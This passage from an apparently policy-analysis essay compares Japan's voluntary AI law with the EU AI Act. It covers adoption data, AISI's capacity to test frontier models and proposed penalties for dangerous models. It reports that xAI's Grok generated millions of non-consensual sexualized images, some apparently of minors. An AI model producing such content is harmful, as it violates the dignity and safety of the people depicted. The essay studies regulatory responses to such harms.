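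The EU AI Act also helps smaller companies. A start-up that builds a product on another firm's model needs to know what the model can and cannot do, but may have little power to make the firm tell it. The Act entitles the start-up to that information. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains that the start-up can complain to the Commission if the developer breaks the rules.

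The last argument is that binding rules can catch faults earlier. A recruitment system that discriminates may reject thousands of people before anyone notices, and many of them will never learn why. The EU's high-risk duties are meant to find such faults before the system goes on sale. Japan's government can also study AI before anything goes wrong, but the cases Article 16 requires it to analyse are those in which someone's rights have already been violated.

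However, this protection does not yet apply to high-risk systems. The duties on recruitment systems do not start until December 2027, and the EU will generally exempt products already on sale by then unless their design changes significantly. Companies therefore have a reason to start selling their systems before the deadline and then leave them as they are.

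## Where the two approaches part, and what the evidence shows

Supporters of Japan's approach expect light rules to increase AI use and investment, and companies to cooperate when something goes wrong. Supporters of the EU's approach doubt both, and think a government needs legal powers to judge the most capable models. Japan has begun to change its position. In November 2026, the expert panel outlined a bill that would add penalties to the AI Promotion Act.

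### Whether light rules raise AI use and investment

The first Basic Plan set a target of half the public using AI, rising later to 80 per cent. It also aimed to attract about 1 trillion yen of private investment, separate from the public money Takaichi promised that month. The second plan has no target for use. It provides for benchmarks instead, which a working group that includes Yutaka Matsuo is due to choose by March 2027.

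The most detailed usage figures predate both plans. InfoCom Research surveyed 96,156 workers across Japan online in July 2025. The Cabinet Office used their answers to calculate how many worked at places that used generative AI, according to the news site 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026).

| Industry | Workers whose workplace used generative AI |
|---|---|
| Information and communications | 46.8% |
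| Finance | 38.5% |
| Energy | 32.3% |
| Manufacturing | 30.5% |
| Public administration | 25.6% |
| Education | 20.6% |
| Construction | 17.7% |
| Logistics and transport | 12.4% |
| Health, care and welfare | 8.9% |

The Cabinet Office counted workplaces that were only testing AI or that let volunteers use it, so regular use was probably lower. The survey does not measure use by the general public, so it cannot show how close Japan is to 50 per cent. It took place before the Act was fully in effect and before Takaichi became Prime Minister, so it is useful as a baseline for judging her policies but does not measure their results.

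Adoption was about five times as high in information and communications as in health and care, although the same AI law covers both. Other differences between industries, such as how much of the work is done at a desk, must therefore matter a great deal. Finance had the second-highest adoption despite being heavily regulated. Adoption was lowest in construction, transport and care, which are short of workers and which Takaichi expects AI to help most.

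Japan had no binding AI law up to 2025, yet the second plan acknowledges that the country fell further behind growing countries in both AI use and private investment. It adds that AI use at work jumped even in countries with smaller economies than Japan's. Light rules were therefore not enough for Japan to keep up. Japan might have fallen even further behind with stricter rules, so the comparison does not show that regulation is harmless.

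Some of the obstacles have little to do with AI law. According to the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026), Japanese schools ranked 54th of 55 countries for AI use in an OECD comparison. The party blames a lack of teacher training, a cautious culture and slow purchasing of tools.

Unclear rules may be another obstacle to AI use. According to the expert panel's minutes, panel member Shinichi Yamaguchi said in April 2026 that companies used to lack staff and knowledge, but now had vague worries about data leaks and the law. In June, the lawyer Shinnosuke Fukuoka said that uncertainty about who is responsible was holding back Japanese companies' use of AI agents. If they are right, a clear rule could increase use even if it added a duty.

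The evidence on investment is weaker still. The Cabinet Office's July slides include a forecast that AI-related investment, for instance in data centres, will triple from 0.4 trillion yen in 2024 to 1.2 trillion in 2029. Even if this happens, it will be hard to say why, because the government is also offering subsidies and tax incentives, and data centres depend on electricity and chips.

A better test would compare similar companies before and after a rule takes effect. The EU's duties on AI recruitment systems start in December 2027. Researchers could track how the number of European employers using such systems changes after that date, and compare this with changes among Japanese employers and in European uses of AI that the duties do not cover. They would need to start collecting the same data in both places now.

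### Whether companies cooperate when harm occurs

The best-known case is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI on the social network X. According to the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), Grok produced about 3 million such images between 29 December 2025 and 9 January 2026, and 23,000 of them probably showed minors. The figures come from the OECD's incident monitor and are not the OECD's official view.

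On 16 January Kimi Onoda, then the AI minister, said the government had asked X to make immediate improvements and had received no response, according to The Vibes' *Japan launches probe into X's AI service Grok over inappropriate image concerns* (2026). Kwaak's *Japan rebukes X over Grok sexual deepfake images, promises action* (2026) reports that the government threatened "all possible measures". It is unclear whether Onoda relied on Article 16 of the Act, which covers investigations and advice, or made a request as any minister could.

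By then xAI had already changed Grok, announcing on 14 January that it had stopped all users from using the chatbot to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) links the decision to widespread criticism. Japan's request may have added to the pressure, but several other countries were also taking action. The case therefore shows that a company may respond to worldwide criticism, but it is little evidence of whether one would respond to Japan alone.

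The EU acted no faster than Japan. The European Commission opened an inquiry into X on 26 January, as Rankin (2026) reports in *EU launches inquiry into X over sexually explicit images made by Grok*. It used the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, because the EU AI Act did not yet ban systems of this kind. But the Commission could continue its inquiry and impose a fine even after the company had changed its product, while Japan's AI law allowed only further requests and advice.

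A second case is more encouraging for Japan. A foreign company's video generator produced content resembling famous Japanese works, and copyright holders objected. The Liberal Democratic Party reports that requests from the government or the party have led foreign companies to make some improvements in such cases. But the party doesn't think this is enough, and wants the Cabinet Office to ask companies whose systems often produce infringing material to prevent it and to explain what data they trained on.

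Members of the expert panel also wanted the government to use Article 16 more. Naoto Ikegai pointed out in April that it only allows officials to collect information on a voluntary basis, and asked how to make their advice effective as AI becomes part of society's infrastructure. Atsushi Okada, a lawyer, wanted quick investigations of malicious infringements and help for copyright holders willing to license their work. In the second plan, the government promises to use the article more flexibly.

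Two cases are too few to judge voluntary cooperation, and both involved well-known companies under public pressure. The government could provide better evidence by publishing each request it makes under Article 16, how long the company took to reply and what the company changed in response. Refusals by little-known companies would be the most informative, because those companies have less reputation to lose.

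### Whether Japan can judge the most capable models

AISI had about 30 staff in December 2025, when Takaichi asked for 200. In an urgent proposal that month, her party set 60 as a first step. The party also wanted every ministry to send staff to AISI, and wanted AISI to be able to pay experts more than civil servants earn. Onoda said in April that the government was adding staff, but it is unclear how many AISI now has.

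The party also wanted developers to ask AISI to test their most advanced models before release. AISI would at first rely on other public bodies and companies for some of this work, and later do it alone. The second plan includes active evaluation of high-performance AI, especially of what models can do in cyberattacks. AISI's agreement with Anthropic may help, but little public evidence shows which advanced models AISI has tested or what it found.

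The question became urgent in April 2026 when, according to the white paper, it emerged that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could find large numbers of unknown weaknesses in major software on its own. Anthropic held back the model's general release for security reasons. The Japanese government responded with Project YATA-Shield, a package of cybersecurity measures. On 18 May it warned ministries and infrastructure operators to prepare for faster attacks, and it later began checking important government systems with several AI models, according to the panel's June minutes.

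Mythos also showed the limits of testing a model as an ordinary customer. AISI can buy access to a model that is on sale, but it needs the developer's agreement to test one that has been held back. Developers are most likely to hold back the most dangerous models. More staff would let AISI run better tests, but would not give it access to these models.

Access without enough staff would not help much either. Akiko Murakami, who heads AISI, told the panel in April that Japan needed its own ability to measure AI, with measures that differ by field. Ren Ito of Sakana AI argued in June that it was unfair to leave companies to work out which models they needed for cybersecurity, and that a public body should give them technical guidance. AISI could give that guidance only if it had tested the models itself.

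Tests also go out of date quickly. An October issues paper for the government's new AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council gives figures for the length of tasks that AI agents can complete with 80 per cent success, measured by the time a human expert would need. That length rose from about one second in 2019 to about three hours in 2026, doubling roughly every seven months, 日本時事新聞 reports. The paper also raises the possibility that AI will improve itself rapidly. It notes that government bodies in other major countries keep evaluating advanced AI, and raises the question of whether Japan should set up a system to do the same.

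The voluntary approach would look much stronger if AISI regularly received the most capable models before release, including from companies it had no earlier agreement with, and could publish findings that a developer disliked. If a developer refused even once to cooperate over a dangerous model, that would be strong evidence for a legal power to compel cooperation.

### How the review of the Act led to penalties

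In its May 2026 white paper, the ruling party's AI subcommittee asked the Cabinet Office to consider penalties for companies that ignore Article 16 requests in bad faith. Its main reason was that Japan might have less information in an emergency than the United States, Europe and China, because they have broad legal powers over AI. The subcommittee also wanted the government to keep examining whether operators of AI that serves as important infrastructure should have to report on their safety arrangements.

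In June, press reports suggested that the government might introduce penalties. The clause on the Act in the June draft of the second plan contained none, and committed the government only to reviewing the Act and related systems actively and continuously. The July plan kept this wording, and Takaichi did not mention penalties in her remarks that month.

The detailed work began in the autumn under Toshiharu Furukawa, who had replaced Onoda as AI minister. Furukawa co-chairs the AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council with Minoru Kihara, who asked for the review at its first meeting but set no deadline.

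The drafting went to a seven-member working group under the expert panel, and it moved quickly:

- **28 October:** the scheduled date of its first meeting. Its task was to deal with serious danger to people's lives from misuse or unexpected behaviour of high-performance AI.
- **11 November:** officials presented a first draft. Companies whose AI exceeded a certain level of performance would have to take safety measures and report to the government, which could issue recommendations and then orders backed by penalties, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026).
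- **18 November:** an outline described the AI concerned as models that someone could misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear terrorism. It covered foreign companies and limited penalties to those that fail to report or disobey an order, according to 日本時事新聞.
- **27 November:** the panel outlined a draft bill to strengthen the state's authority and introduce penalties, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026).

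*Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports proposed penalties of up to 100 million yen in fines for businesses and up to a year in prison for individuals. Officials could also inspect companies with inadequate safety measures. The article is from a small technology news site, and the figures may change before the government submits a bill.

If they are right, the fine would be tiny for a large developer. The company in the earlier example, with turnover of 10 billion euros, earns 100 million yen in about half an hour, while the EU's maximum fine would cost it about 11 days of revenue. Inspections, publicity and the possibility of prison would probably matter more, though some of these may be hard to use against a company with no office or staff in Japan.

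The outline would bring Japan closer to the EU's rules on general-purpose models with systemic risk. However, the EU can fine a developer for breaking a safety duty. Under the Japanese outline, a developer that neglected safety would face a penalty only if it then failed to report or disobeyed an order. The EU also starts from the amount of computing used in training, whereas the Japanese drafts refer to performance. Performance is more closely tied to the danger, but measuring it again depends on AISI.

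The outline also leaves much of the Act voluntary. It contains no equivalent of the EU's duties on recruitment systems, and the Grok images would probably fall outside it, since they did not involve cyberattacks or terrorism. The party's idea of penalties for ignoring Article 16 requests could have covered a case like Grok. It is unclear whether the bill would let AISI demand access to a model. Reports from developers would help the government, but in July Takaichi had promised testing of the models themselves.

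### Those who want binding duties and those who fear them

George Shishido, a professor at the University of Tokyo and a member of the working group, wants a legal basis for the government to receive reports from AI developers. He told the new council that it should combine these reports with public information and voluntary disclosures from developers, then assess the situation and inform the public quickly. He is concerned that self-improving AI could destabilise society. A legal basis matters for speed as well as punishment, because a government that has to negotiate for information during a crisis may get it too late.

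Ikegai also said in April that Japan needs a way to trust AI models it did not build, because its industrial strategy is to concentrate on applying AI, often using core technology from elsewhere. Yosuke Okada, the head of ABEJA, said the government should consider requiring some safety mechanisms, with AI rather than people doing the checking.

The Japan Association of New Economy wants self-regulation based on guidelines to remain the norm. It told the government in June that companies would hold back if they had to keep adapting to new rules between planning a product and selling it. It also opposed any rule that would force companies to reveal trade secrets, such as details of how they train a model, and argued that separate rules from each ministry would add further costs.

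These are reasonable concerns about broad regulation, but the November outline would apply only to companies that provide very capable models. Most Japanese businesses use AI that others have built, so they would have no new duties. They could still be affected if a foreign developer delayed a model's release in Japan or didn't offer it there. The evidence so far doesn't show how likely this is.

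The association also weakens its own case for relying on guidance by proposing that companies that follow the guidelines face less liability when something goes wrong. It argues that they otherwise have no incentive to follow them. The proposal would give guidance a legal effect by offering a reward instead of a penalty. This might suit ordinary business uses of AI, where a company can be sued for damages, but it would do less about a cyberattack or act of terrorism, where the damage could far exceed what any company could pay.

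Miho Naganuma of NEC took a middle position in April, writing that companies were already improving their own practices and that a system for sharing information about AI should encourage this without duplicating existing cybersecurity rules. Kyoko Yoshinaga of Keio University told the new council that Japan's combination of guidelines and existing laws had attracted international attention. She suggested reviewing the laws for individual fields, such as medicine, transport and workplace safety, as AI becomes more autonomous, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI改革会議の初会合議事録、有識者9人の発言判明 AIエージェントの契約や自治体の費用負担* (2026). Neither view rules out binding duties for a few dangerous models.

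### What the government has decided

As of early December 2026, the Cabinet has committed to reviewing the Act and strengthening AISI. The new duties and penalties are still proposals. The government would have to submit a bill, and the Diet would have to pass it.

The three tasks on AX that Takaichi set on 1 October are due by the end of December. The draft principles for regulatory reform favour updating rules as trials reveal risks, rather than imposing uniform rules in advance. They would also generally allow safe trials that gather data for AI development. The government is therefore considering looser rules for most uses of AI and stricter ones for the most capable models.

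The date of the next Basic Plan is less clear. On 29 October, Takaichi told Furukawa at the Council on Economic and Fiscal Policy to set out the picture of AX by the end of the year and to revise the plan. This could mean that both are due in December. But the schedule officials gave the expert panel three days earlier puts "Basic Plan 3.0" in about June 2027, after an interim report at the end of this year.
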